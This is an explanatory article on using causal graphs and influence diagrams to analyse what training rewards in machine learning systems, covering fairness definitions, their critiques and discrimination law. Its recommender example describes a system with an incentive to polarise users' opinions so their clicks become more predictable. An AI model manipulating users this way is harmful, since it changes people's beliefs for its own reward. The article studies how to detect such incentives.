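# Using causal graphs to detect unfair incentives and unsafe behaviour in machine learning systems

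## What are a causal graph and an incentive in a machine learning system?

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Geneticists began drawing these diagrams about a century ago, and social scientists and epidemiologists later adopted them to state their assumptions about how their data arose. Since 2019, a group of AI researchers, several of them at the AI company DeepMind, has drawn causal graphs of machine learning systems and the parts of the world they interact with. One node stands for the system's output, another for the score the system is trained to maximise, and the rest for things in the world that the output depends on or changes.

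An analyst can often use such a graph to work out the system's incentives. In this literature, an incentive is a property of a training set-up rather than a psychological state. Roughly, an incentive is present when every behaviour that earns the top score shares some feature, such as predictions that change with an applicant's race.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples. In the first, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and decides whom to admit based on the predictions. It wants accurate predictions, but it does not want the model to treat applicants differently by gender or race. Characteristics like these, which should not affect how people are treated, are called protected attributes. In the second example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks during training. Its designers are happy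 for it to match posts to the user's interests, but they do not want it to use polarising posts to change the user so that their clicks are easier to predict.

### The two graphs

Take the university first. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, so an arrow runs from race to high school. The school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade the student later gets at university. That makes a line of three arrows:

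race → high school → education → grade

The model's inputs are each applicant's high school and gender, so each has an arrow to the predicted grade. Accuracy depends on how the predicted grade compares with the real one, so both grades have an arrow to accuracy, bringing the graph's total to seven arrows.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be tiny or zero. Gender has no arrow to high school, education or grade, because the example assumes that gender makes no difference to performance in this cohort. Race has no arrow to the predicted grade, because race is not an input to the model.

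The recommender's graph starts with the user's original opinions, which are those held before seeing any posts. The system estimates these opinions and uses the estimate to choose posts, so an arrow runs from original opinions to the model of opinions, and another runs from that model to the posts. The user's later opinions depend on both the original opinions and the posts, so both have arrows to a node called influenced opinions. Clicks depend on which posts are shown and on what the user thinks by then, so posts and influenced opinions both have arrows to clicks.

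Both drawings are directed acyclic graphs, which means that every edge has a direction and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. That is why the user's opinions need two nodes, one for before the posts and one for after. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows straight into it. A directed path is a route that always follows the arrows, and a node's descendants are all the nodes that such paths reach from it. For example, the predicted grade is a descendant of race, by way of high school, even though the model has no access to race.

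### From a graph to a model

A graph shows which variables directly affect which, and leaves open how. A structural causal model supplies the rest. It gives each variable $V$ an equation,

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the parents of $V$ and $\mathcal{E}^V$ is a random term that stands for everything the modeller left out. The random terms are independent of one another. Once they have values, the equations fix every variable in turn, working down the arrows, so all the uncertainty in the model comes from the random terms. Many different models fit one graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a learning system in practice never has the full model, only the assumptions in the graph.

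A cut-down recommender, with invented numbers, shows how the equations work. Let $D$ be 1 if the posts are political and 0 if they are not. Let $O$ be 1 if the user ends up with polarised opinions, and let $U$ be the number of clicks. Half of all users are susceptible to political posts ($S = 1$) and half are not ($S = 0$). Independently of that, half have a small appetite for clicking ($B = 1$) and half a larger one ($B = 3$). The equations are

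$$O = D \times S, \qquad U = B + D + 3\,O.$$

Political posts polarise the susceptible users. They also draw one extra click from anybody, and a polarised user clicks three more times on top.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x. The average user clicks 2 times under do(D = 0) and 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 times under do(D = 1), where the 1.5 comes from the half of users who are susceptible and click three more times each. So the average effect of political posts is 2.5 extra clicks per user.

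Past data can give a quite different answer. Suppose the platform had shown political posts only to people with a large appetite for clicking (the graph would then need an arrow from appetite to posts). Users who saw political posts would average 5.5 clicks and the others 1, a gap of 4.5. This problem is called confounding. The do() notation distinguishes the effect of showing political posts from the gap observed in past data.

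Counterfactuals concern a particular person. Suppose a user saw political posts and clicked 5 times, and we want to know how often the same user would have clicked on apolitical ones. We first use the evidence to infer the random terms. With political posts, 5 clicks can only come from $B = 1$ and $S = 1$. We then set $D = 0$, keep the user's random terms fixed, and recompute, which gives 1 click. Another user who saw political posts and clicked 4 times must have $B = 3$ and $S = 0$, and would have clicked 3 times on apolitical posts. The intervention gave an average of 2 clicks across all users, whereas the counterfactual uses evidence about the individual. Complaints of unfairness often have this form, such as when we ask whether an applicant would have got the same prediction had she been of another race.

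Subscripts mark these hypothetical values, so $O_d$ is the opinion the user would hold if the posts were $d$. A nested counterfactual puts one hypothetical value inside another. For example, $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks if the posts stay as they are but the user holds the opinion they would have had under posts $d$. If the actual posts are apolitical, the user with $B = 1$ and $S = 1$ gives 1 click. If the posts stay apolitical but the user holds the opinion that political posts would have produced, the total is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 clicks. Political posts would give this user 5 clicks in total, four more than apolitical posts. Three of those four come from the changed opinion, and one comes directly from the posts.

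Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain nested counterfactuals with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as if it had been put online.

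### When one variable carries information about another

Influence runs only forwards along an arrow, but information runs both ways, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, although hosing the ground doesn't cause rain. Following the arrows from a variable is therefore enough to find what it can influence, but finding what it can provide information about requires a separate test called d-separation, which is based on how three neighbouring nodes can connect.

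In a chain, such as race → high school → education, each end carries information about the other only while the middle value is unknown. In this cohort, a student's race helps predict their education if we don't know their high school, but adds nothing once we do.

In a fork, the arrows point outwards from a shared cause, as in predicted grade ← high school → education. The prediction is informative about education even though neither affects the other, because the school affects both. Here too, once the school is known, the prediction gives no further information about education.

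A collider has arrows pointing inwards, and it behaves in the opposite way. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Suppose that on any night there is a burglar with probability 0.1 and, independently, a small earthquake with probability 0.1, and that the alarm rings only if at least one of them happens, and always does then. News of an earthquake alone leaves the chance of a burglar at 10%. The alarm rings on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of nights, so if it is ringing, the chance of a burglar is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the chance drops back to 10%, since the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The two unrelated events have become informative about each other because the owner knows about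 their common effect. A phone call from the security company would do the same even if the owner hadn't heard the alarm, because the company calls only when the alarm has gone off.

A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is known, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is known. The set d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them.

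The university graph has a path on which all of this happens at once:

gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade

Suppose a model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and school, and marks women down. An admissions officer knows an applicant's gender and predicted grade but not her school. If a woman has the same predicted grade as a man, her school must have raised her prediction more than his did, because school is the only other input. Her gender therefore gives the officer information about her future grade, even though gender affects only the prediction. The predicted grade is a collider, and knowing it opens the path between gender and future grade. Knowing the school as well closes the path again.

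Verma and Pearl showed in 1988 that if a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are independent given the set in every model with that graph. Geiger and Pearl, and also Meek, later showed that if the set does not d-separate them, they are dependent given the set in at least one model with that graph, though not necessarily in the model that describes the actual world.

### Adding a decision and an objective

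An ordinary causal graph has only one type of node. *Agent Incentives* uses a causal influence diagram, which distinguishes the part of the system that training can adjust from the part that training scores. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, are the outputs the system chooses. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, are what the system is trained to maximise. All other nodes are structure nodes, which some papers call chance nodes. In the university's diagram, the predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. In the recommender's diagram, the posts are the decision and clicks are the utility.

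Arrows into a decision, usually drawn as dotted lines, are called information links. They show what the system observes before it decides. The link from gender to predicted grade means only that the applicant's gender is one of the model's inputs. The analysis is meant to find out, among other things, whether the prediction will vary with gender.

A diagram plus equations for every node except the decision makes what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model. The missing equation is the policy: a function, possibly with some randomness of its own, that maps what the system observes to what it does. Training looks for a good one. Once a policy $\pi$ is in place, the whole thing is an ordinary structural causal model again, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy is any policy that achieves

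$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. In the cut-down recommender, which observes nothing about the user, the optimal policy is to show political posts every time, for 4.5 expected clicks against 2.

There is often more than one optimal policy. Suppose two different predictions would be equally accurate on average for applicants from some school. A model that chose between them by gender would be optimal, and so would a model that ignored gender. The main incentive definitions are therefore based on what holds under all optimal policies. Unfairness that appears in one optimal model but not in another doesn't count as incentivised, because training permits it but doesn't reward it.

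The 2021 paper covers only diagrams with one decision. These can still represent supervised learning (predicting labels from examples) and the choice of a whole policy at once for a system that acts many times.

A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. This term is useful because an analyst usually has the graph but not the numbers. The recommender's graph admits an incentive to influence the user's opinions, and the model above has this incentive because polarised users produce three extra clicks. If that 3 were changed to 0, the graph would still fit, because a variable need not depend on every parent. Political posts would still be optimal and would still polarise half the users who see them, but the polarisation would be a side effect, because it would no longer add any clicks. An analyst with only the graph could not tell the two models apart.

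Finding that a graph admits an incentive is a warning that the system may have it, depending on the numbers involved. A negative finding is much stronger, because no choice of equations will produce an incentive that the graph does not admit. Everitt and colleagues call this reliance on structure both a strength and a weakness. The method allows formal conclusions without knowing the quantities involved, but it cannot rank two incentives by strength.

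### Why look at what training rewards

Causal analysis can be used alongside testing to find out whether a model is unfair or manipulative, and it has some advantages that testing lacks. A developer can draw the diagram before training anything, when the inputs and objective are still easy to change. The analysis does not require anybody to understand the inside of the trained system. It also covers every optimal model at once. If the university retrains each year, last year's test results apply to a model no longer in use, but the diagram still holds as long as the causal relationships stay the same. Carey and colleagues consider the ability to assess a whole training regime, rather than one model, the main virtue of an incentive-based approach to fairness.

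We also need to identify what an incentive belongs to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30, so the optimal policy is to choose right. If the two cheese probabilities are swapped, a mouse that learns from repeated trials will switch to choosing left and still find the cheese with probability 0.70, while a mouse with a fixed habit will keep choosing right and find it with probability 0.30.

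Most trained systems resemble the mouse with the habit. If their environment changed, they would behave differently only if someone retrained them in it. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition, the training process is an agent, but the fixed policy it produces generally is not. The causal approach likewise uses "incentive" to mean what the training process selects for.

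It also means that we can intervene either before or after the policy is chosen. Only an earlier intervention can affect which policy training produces. A counterfactual about how a finished model would treat an applicant of a different race is of the later kind, because the policy stays fixed.

The approach needs two assumptions, and the more demanding one is that the graph is right. Every arrow must be causal, including those that lead into the decision, and data alone may not show which arrows are correct. Suppose posts determined the user's opinion exactly, and the opinion determined clicks exactly. A graph in which posts affect clicks directly, with no arrow from opinion to clicks, would also fit the data under every policy. But because it has no path from posts through opinion to clicks, it would wrongly imply that the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and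 colleagues use an abstract version of this case to explain why they require a fully causal diagram. Miller, Milli and Hardt had argued in 2019 that inferring incentives always requires some causal assumptions. The designers know part of the graph for certain because they chose the system's inputs and wrote its objective, but they are not certain how race affects schooling or how posts affect beliefs.

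Incentive analysis also assumes that the learner is close to optimal. Carey and colleagues describe a system "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. A weak learner may never find a way to polarise users that serves its goals, and it may rely on an input that doesn't help it. Incentives are also only one influence on behaviour. Others include limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm, according to Everitt and colleagues.

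### Where the framework came from

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s to help people make better choices. The idea of valuing information before making a decision goes back to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The arrows in influence diagrams did not have to be causal. Pearl's work, collected in his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), supplied structural causal models and the do() notation. Several people tried to combine the two approaches. In the 1990s, Heckerman and Shachter required only the arrows downstream of the decision to be causal, which is not enough to analyse how a decision responds to race. In 2002, Philip Dawid sketched influence diagrams with equations attached.

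The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues used the diagram to predict what a trained system does, rather than to help somebody decide. It defined an incentive to observe a variable and an incentive to intervene on one. Both definitions proved too broad. Carey and colleagues objected a year later that a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. They added structural equations to the diagrams so that they could use counterfactuals to define narrower incentives, limited to what a system can respond to or affect. *Agent Incentives* merged the two papers in 2021 and settled the terminology. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, the older term "observation incentive" became value of information, "intervention incentive" became value of control, and "control incentive"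 became instrumental control incentive.

Other researchers have since used these diagrams. *MONA* (2025) uses one of the 2021 criteria to compare its training scheme with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

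In the university example, the relevant paths in the diagram lead into the decision, which is the predicted grade. One path starts at race and passes through high school, and the concern is a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy changes some predictions if race changes. In the recommender example, the relevant paths lead out of the decision, from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. The concern there is an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the effect of the posts on opinions matters to how many clicks the system gets. Fairness work mostly looks at paths into the decision and safety work mostly at paths out of it, but there are exceptions, such as a shutdown button, which is an input that designers want the system to respond to.

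## Which effects of a protected attribute on a decision are unfair?

A model can give an applicant a different prediction because of her race even if race is not an input. The university's model, for example, can do this through her high school. Fairness through unawareness, the policy of removing the protected attribute from the inputs, does not block that path. Causal definitions of fairness concern the paths from the protected attribute to the prediction, and they differ mainly in which paths they allow.

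### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $X$ for the person's other observed characteristics and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction or decision. With a subscript for the hypothetical value, $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the decision the person would get if their attribute were $a'$. Counterfactual fairness then requires that

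$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid a, x) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid a, x)$$

for every possible decision $y$ and every alternative value $a'$, whatever the person's actual attribute $a$ and characteristics $x$. Both sides use the same evidence about the same person. Only the attribute differs.

We check counterfactual fairness with the same three steps we used to find an individual user's clicks in the recommender example. We infer the person's background factors (the model's random terms) from what we observe, change the attribute, and recompute everything downstream of it, including the decision. An auditor who changes only the race on an application form is not testing counterfactual fairness, because an applicant of another race might also have gone to a different school and got different grades.

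Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. As an example with invented numbers, let $A$ be 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else, with half of all drivers in each group. Aggressiveness $U$ has mean 0 and variance 0.75. A driver's liking for red cars is $X = A + U$, and their accident risk is $Y = U$.

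If the insurer predicts risk only from a driver's preference for red cars, the best linear formula is $0.75X - 0.375$. A driver with $A = 1$ and $X = 1.5$ must have an aggressiveness of 0.5. If this driver were of another race, their preference for red cars would be 0.5, and their predicted risk would be 0 instead of 0.75. The formula is therefore unfair to this driver even though it doesn't use race. If the insurer also uses race, the best formula becomes $X - A$, which equals the driver's aggressiveness. The prediction is then 0.5 whatever the driver's race, so using race removes the unfairness.

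Kusner and colleagues also prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute, because changing the attribute doesn't change those variables. An attribute can therefore make a decision counterfactually unfair only if it is an ancestor of the decision, meaning that a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. We can apply this ancestor lemma using only the graph. A directed path doesn't guarantee unfairness, though, because the effects along two paths can cancel, as they do in the formula $X - A$. We also can't tell from a path whether training rewards the model for using it, which is the question of response incentives.

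Few useful facts about a person are unaffected by race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues suggest inferring the background factors and basing predictions on those. They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores, earlier grades, race and sex. A model with all the inputs had a typical error (root mean squared) of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894. A model based on an inferred "knowledge" variable had 0.929. Another, which used only the parts of the test scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict, had 0.918. The last two models, which were designed to be fair, had errors about 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. They are fair only if the assumed causal models are right, and Kusner and colleagues assumed they were.

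### The Berkeley admissions case

A dispute about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s shows why many people find counterfactual fairness too strict. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) recounts how the statistician Peter Bickel showed that women had applied to more competitive departments. Once he adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men.

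A simplified version has two departments that each treat men and women identically. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easier department and the rest to the harder one, 48 + 4 = 52 get in. If 20 of 100 women apply to the easier department and the rest to the harder one, 12 + 16 = 28 get in. The graph is gender → department → outcome, with no direct arrow from gender to outcome.

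This process is unfair under counterfactual fairness, because some of the women who applied to the harder department would have applied to the easier one if they had been men, and would then have had a 60% chance of admission instead of 20%. Yet no department treated applicants differently because of their gender. Kusner and colleagues themselves consider the gap acceptable if department is a choice under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from the easier subjects could accept the same graph but disagree that the gap is acceptable.

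### Resolving variables, proxies and paths

Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst mark in the graph which effects of a protected attribute are acceptable. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in the Berkeley admissions data. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it.

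From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, paths are acceptable unless they pass through a proxy. A proxy is a descendant of the attribute that is closely correlated with it and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision. A person's name is the usual example. A predictor $R$ shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy $P$ if

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

for all values $p$ and $p'$. In other words, giving applicants different names would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. The predictor may still use the name, provided that it does so only to cancel the name's influence on its other inputs.

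The two viewpoints differ on variables that nobody has labelled. If the high school in our university example is neither resolving nor a proxy, a sceptic objects to its use but a benevolent analyst doesn't. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of the attribute, features, outcomes and predictions is not enough, in general, to determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, because two different graphs can produce the same distribution when only one of them has an unresolved path.

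Labels on variables are also coarse, since one variable can lie on both a fair path and an unfair one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which race affects an applicant's educational opportunities. Those opportunities affect the admissions test score both through how well prepared the applicant is and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. An admissions committee might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but object to the path race → opportunities → test score → decision. Labelling the test score as a resolving variable would excuse both effects.

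Under path-specific fairness, which Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) helped to develop, we judge causal paths rather than variables as fair or unfair. To test the committee's decision, we hypothetically change the applicant's race but let the change affect the decision only through the path we object to. We recalculate the test score using the opportunities the applicant would have had and the preparation they actually have. The decision is fair if the change has no effect on it, on average, among applicants with the same observed characteristics. If we object to every path, this test is the same as counterfactual fairness.

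### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A linear example shows how much of an effect travels along each path. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let $D$ be the leniency of the department an applicant chooses. The admission score is $S$, and

$$D = 0.5A + \varepsilon, \qquad S = A + 4D,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the applicant's own random term. Take a woman with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Her department has leniency 0.2 and her score is 0.8. Had she been a man, she would have chosen a department with leniency 0.7 and scored 1 + 2.8 = 3.8, so the total effect is 3.

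Now suppose the admissions office treated her as a man but she kept the department she actually chose. Her score would be 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the direct effect is 1. The other 2 points come from the change of department:

$$\underbrace{S_{A=1} - S_{A=0}}_{3} = \underbrace{S_{A=1,\,D_{A=0}} - S_{A=0}}_{\text{direct: } 1} + \underbrace{S_{A=1} - S_{A=1,\,D_{A=0}}}_{\text{through department: } 2}.$$

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, here 0.5 × 4. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) extends this to curved relationships and continuous attributes such as age by multiplying derivatives along the path.

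The fairness definitions now recommend different scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Direct effect | Effect through department | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + 4D$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $4D$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $4D - 2A$ | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who treats department as a resolving variable should choose $4D$. Counterfactual fairness rules out $4D$ and permits $4D - 2A$, which takes 2 points off every man's score to offset the effect of his department. That rule has a direct effect of −2, so anyone who objects to direct effects of gender will reject it. The total effect can therefore be zero even when gender has two large effects, because they cancel.

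The split is this simple only because the two effects are additive. If the score were $4AD$ instead, the change of department would raise the same applicant's score by 2 points if the office already treated her as a man, and would not change it otherwise. Analysts then have to choose which change to make first, or average over both orders.

Drawing a complete causal graph is often impractical. Plecko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model instead sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators that lie on paths between them, and the confounders, which are associated with both but which the attribute does not affect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this model to COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with race as the protected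 attribute, the defendant's prior record as a mediator, and birthplace as a confounder.

The model separates direct and indirect effects from a spurious effect, which comes through the confounders. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are two races, the spurious effect is

$$P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid A = a_1) - P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid A = a_0),$$

the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone's race were set to $a_0$. In the department example this is zero, and the average gap between men's and women's scores is 3. If the gap in the data were 3.4, the extra 0.4 would be spurious. Rho and colleagues report a positive spurious effect on COMPAS scores for African-American defendants relative to everyone else.

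Counterfactual fairness does not rule out spurious effects. A risk score based only on birthplace would be counterfactually fair with respect to race, because race is not an ancestor of the score in the causal graph, even if the score gave very different results for different races. Kusner and colleagues answer that if this seems wrong, birthplace should probably be protected too, just as a mother's race should be if her child's race is protected.

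*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses the standard fairness model to audit language models that score résumés. It divides the mediators into qualifications (education and work experience) and demographic proxies (name and address). Its 60,800 synthetic résumés for five occupations follow US population statistics, so the links between race, gender, education and address stay realistic. Older audits often swapped the name on a fixed résumé, which breaks those links. Yu and colleagues tested eight models and found five patterns of discrimination that overall score gaps had hidden. They acknowledge that others could reasonably sort the mediators differently.

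### Can anyone intervene on race?

All of these definitions involve changing somebody's race or gender in a model, and some critics doubt that this means anything. The statistician Paul Holland summarised the general objection in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". Nilforoshan and colleagues cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann among those who have applied it to race. An analyst has to specify what changing a person from white to Black would consist of, but race involves ancestry, appearance, upbringing, neighbourhood and how other people treat the person, and no single intervention controls all of these.

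Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. If we imagine a Black applicant as white, we might picture the same woman with a different name on her form, or a woman born to different parents in a different part of town. A model's output can differ between the two. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

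Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out at once. Some of these are routine. For example, researchers have sent employers identical applications under different names, which changes the race that the employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly define proxy discrimination by an intervention on the proxy, so that nobody has to intervene on race itself.

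This reply works well for direct effects and less well for indirect ones. Changing the name on an application doesn't change which high school the applicant attended, so it can't measure the effect of race on the predicted grade through high school. To measure that effect, the analyst has to specify which aspect of race influences the school attended, such as where a family could buy a house. The objection is therefore a good reason to replace a single "race" node with more specific ones where possible, but it doesn't show that race has no effects.

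### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity is much simpler. It requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so it needs no causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition adds little to it.

They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity. It relies on background factors, which are assumed to be independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions have the same distribution in each group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the person's background factor as its output. This output is independent of the attribute, as a background factor should be, so a predictor that repeats it is counterfactually fair. They also compared three existing algorithms for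 counterfactual fairness with three simple benchmarks, and two of the benchmarks did better than the algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed.

Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, answered in a short note, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He concedes that the first half holds for the simplest kind of graph, where nothing confounds the attribute and the predictor uses only background factors. But it fails once the predictor can use other variables associated with the attribute, as the birthplace example shows.

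He rejects the second half altogether. In a version of his counterexample with invented numbers, test scores average 60 in one group and 70 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A university ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they score above their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, this satisfies demographic parity.

Suppose an applicant from the lower-scoring group scores 80 points and gets a rating of +2. If everyone in her group would have scored 10 points more as a member of the other group, she would have scored 90 and received the same rating, so the ranking is counterfactually fair to her. But if the correlation between a person's actual score and their score as a member of the other group is only 0.5, she would have scored 80 on average, for a rating of +1, and the ranking is not counterfactually fair. The data are identical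 in both cases, and no experiment could distinguish them, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter had anticipated part of this, saying that their result applies to someone who has only a predictor and can choose the causal model freely. The theorem holds under those conditions, but a freely chosen model can't show what would have happened to the applicant, which is what we wanted to know. Silva calls this mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construction as a real cause. His reply also exposes a weakness in his own definition, because whether the university is fair depends on a correlation that nobody can measure. Kusner and colleagues had already conceded that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and that analysts should treat them as provisional.

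### Do causal fairness rules leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They simulated 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. The college can admit only a fixed share of applicants and sees only race and test score. Its decision makers all want more graduates but differ in how much, if at all, they value diversity. For each causal definition of fairness they tested, the best policy satisfying it was Pareto dominated, meaning that another available policy would have produced both more graduates and more diversity.

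Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because the only policies that satisfied it admitted every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score. Under any policy, applicants with some combination of race and test score have the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance these applicants would have had as members of the other group, where they would have had a range of scores. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it equals the maximum. So if every score is possible for them in the other group, everyone in that group must have the highest chance of admission, and the same argument applied to that group shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

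Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the simulation. Under fairly mild conditions, policies satisfying path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. The lottery result needs stronger assumptions. It fails, for example, if changing race would add exactly 10 points to everyone's test score, because two admission thresholds 10 points apart then satisfy counterfactual fairness and still favour the better-prepared. The department example has the same form, which is why $4D - 2A$ can be fair and still rank people. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects of race to vary far too much between people for this exception to matter often.

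In this result, the policies are worse for every decision maker who cares only about graduation and diversity, which is not the same as being worse for everyone. An applicant with a low score might well prefer the lottery. These decision makers also place no value on how race enters the decision. Somebody who thinks it wrong to admit people partly because of biased test coaching may accept that fewer students will graduate if this is avoided. Still, a fairness rule that lowers both graduation and diversity needs a better defence than good intentions, particularly if the people it was meant to protect lose places.

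Silva considers a related worry about loans. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced against them is more likely to default, so a counterfactually fair loan may leave the owner in debt. He suggests that lenders could use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair scores to rank the rest. He also suggests that governments or charities share the losses, so that borrowers don't pay for other people's prejudice. This defence depends on institutions outside the model, which a bank couldn't supply alone.

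### Who decides, and what the law says

People have to choose which attributes are protected and which causal paths are fair, because causal methods don't determine either. Silva calls the choice of attributes a value judgement that should not be left to an automated procedure, and Kilbertus makes the same point about labelling variables in his thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021). Discrimination law settles part of the choice.

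Under the disparate-impact doctrine of Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employment practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the plaintiff first shows a gap in outcomes, often with the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. The employer can then argue that the gap comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. If the two departments in the simplified Berkeley case were hiring staff, women's selection rate would be 54% of men's (28/52), and the court would have to decide whether the path through choice of department excused the gap. The employer would find it much harder to defend a gap that ran through names or addresses.

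Disparate treatment, the other main US doctrine, is closer to a ban on direct effects, and it can conflict with counterfactual fairness. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, which is what $4D - 2A$ does. The rule $4D$ makes no such adjustment, but its users might have to justify the effect through department. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal the statute.

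EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral-looking practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Rho and colleagues think causal measures represent the US and EU doctrines well. The match is only approximate, though, because the outcome gap that starts a disparate-impact case includes spurious effects as well as causal ones.

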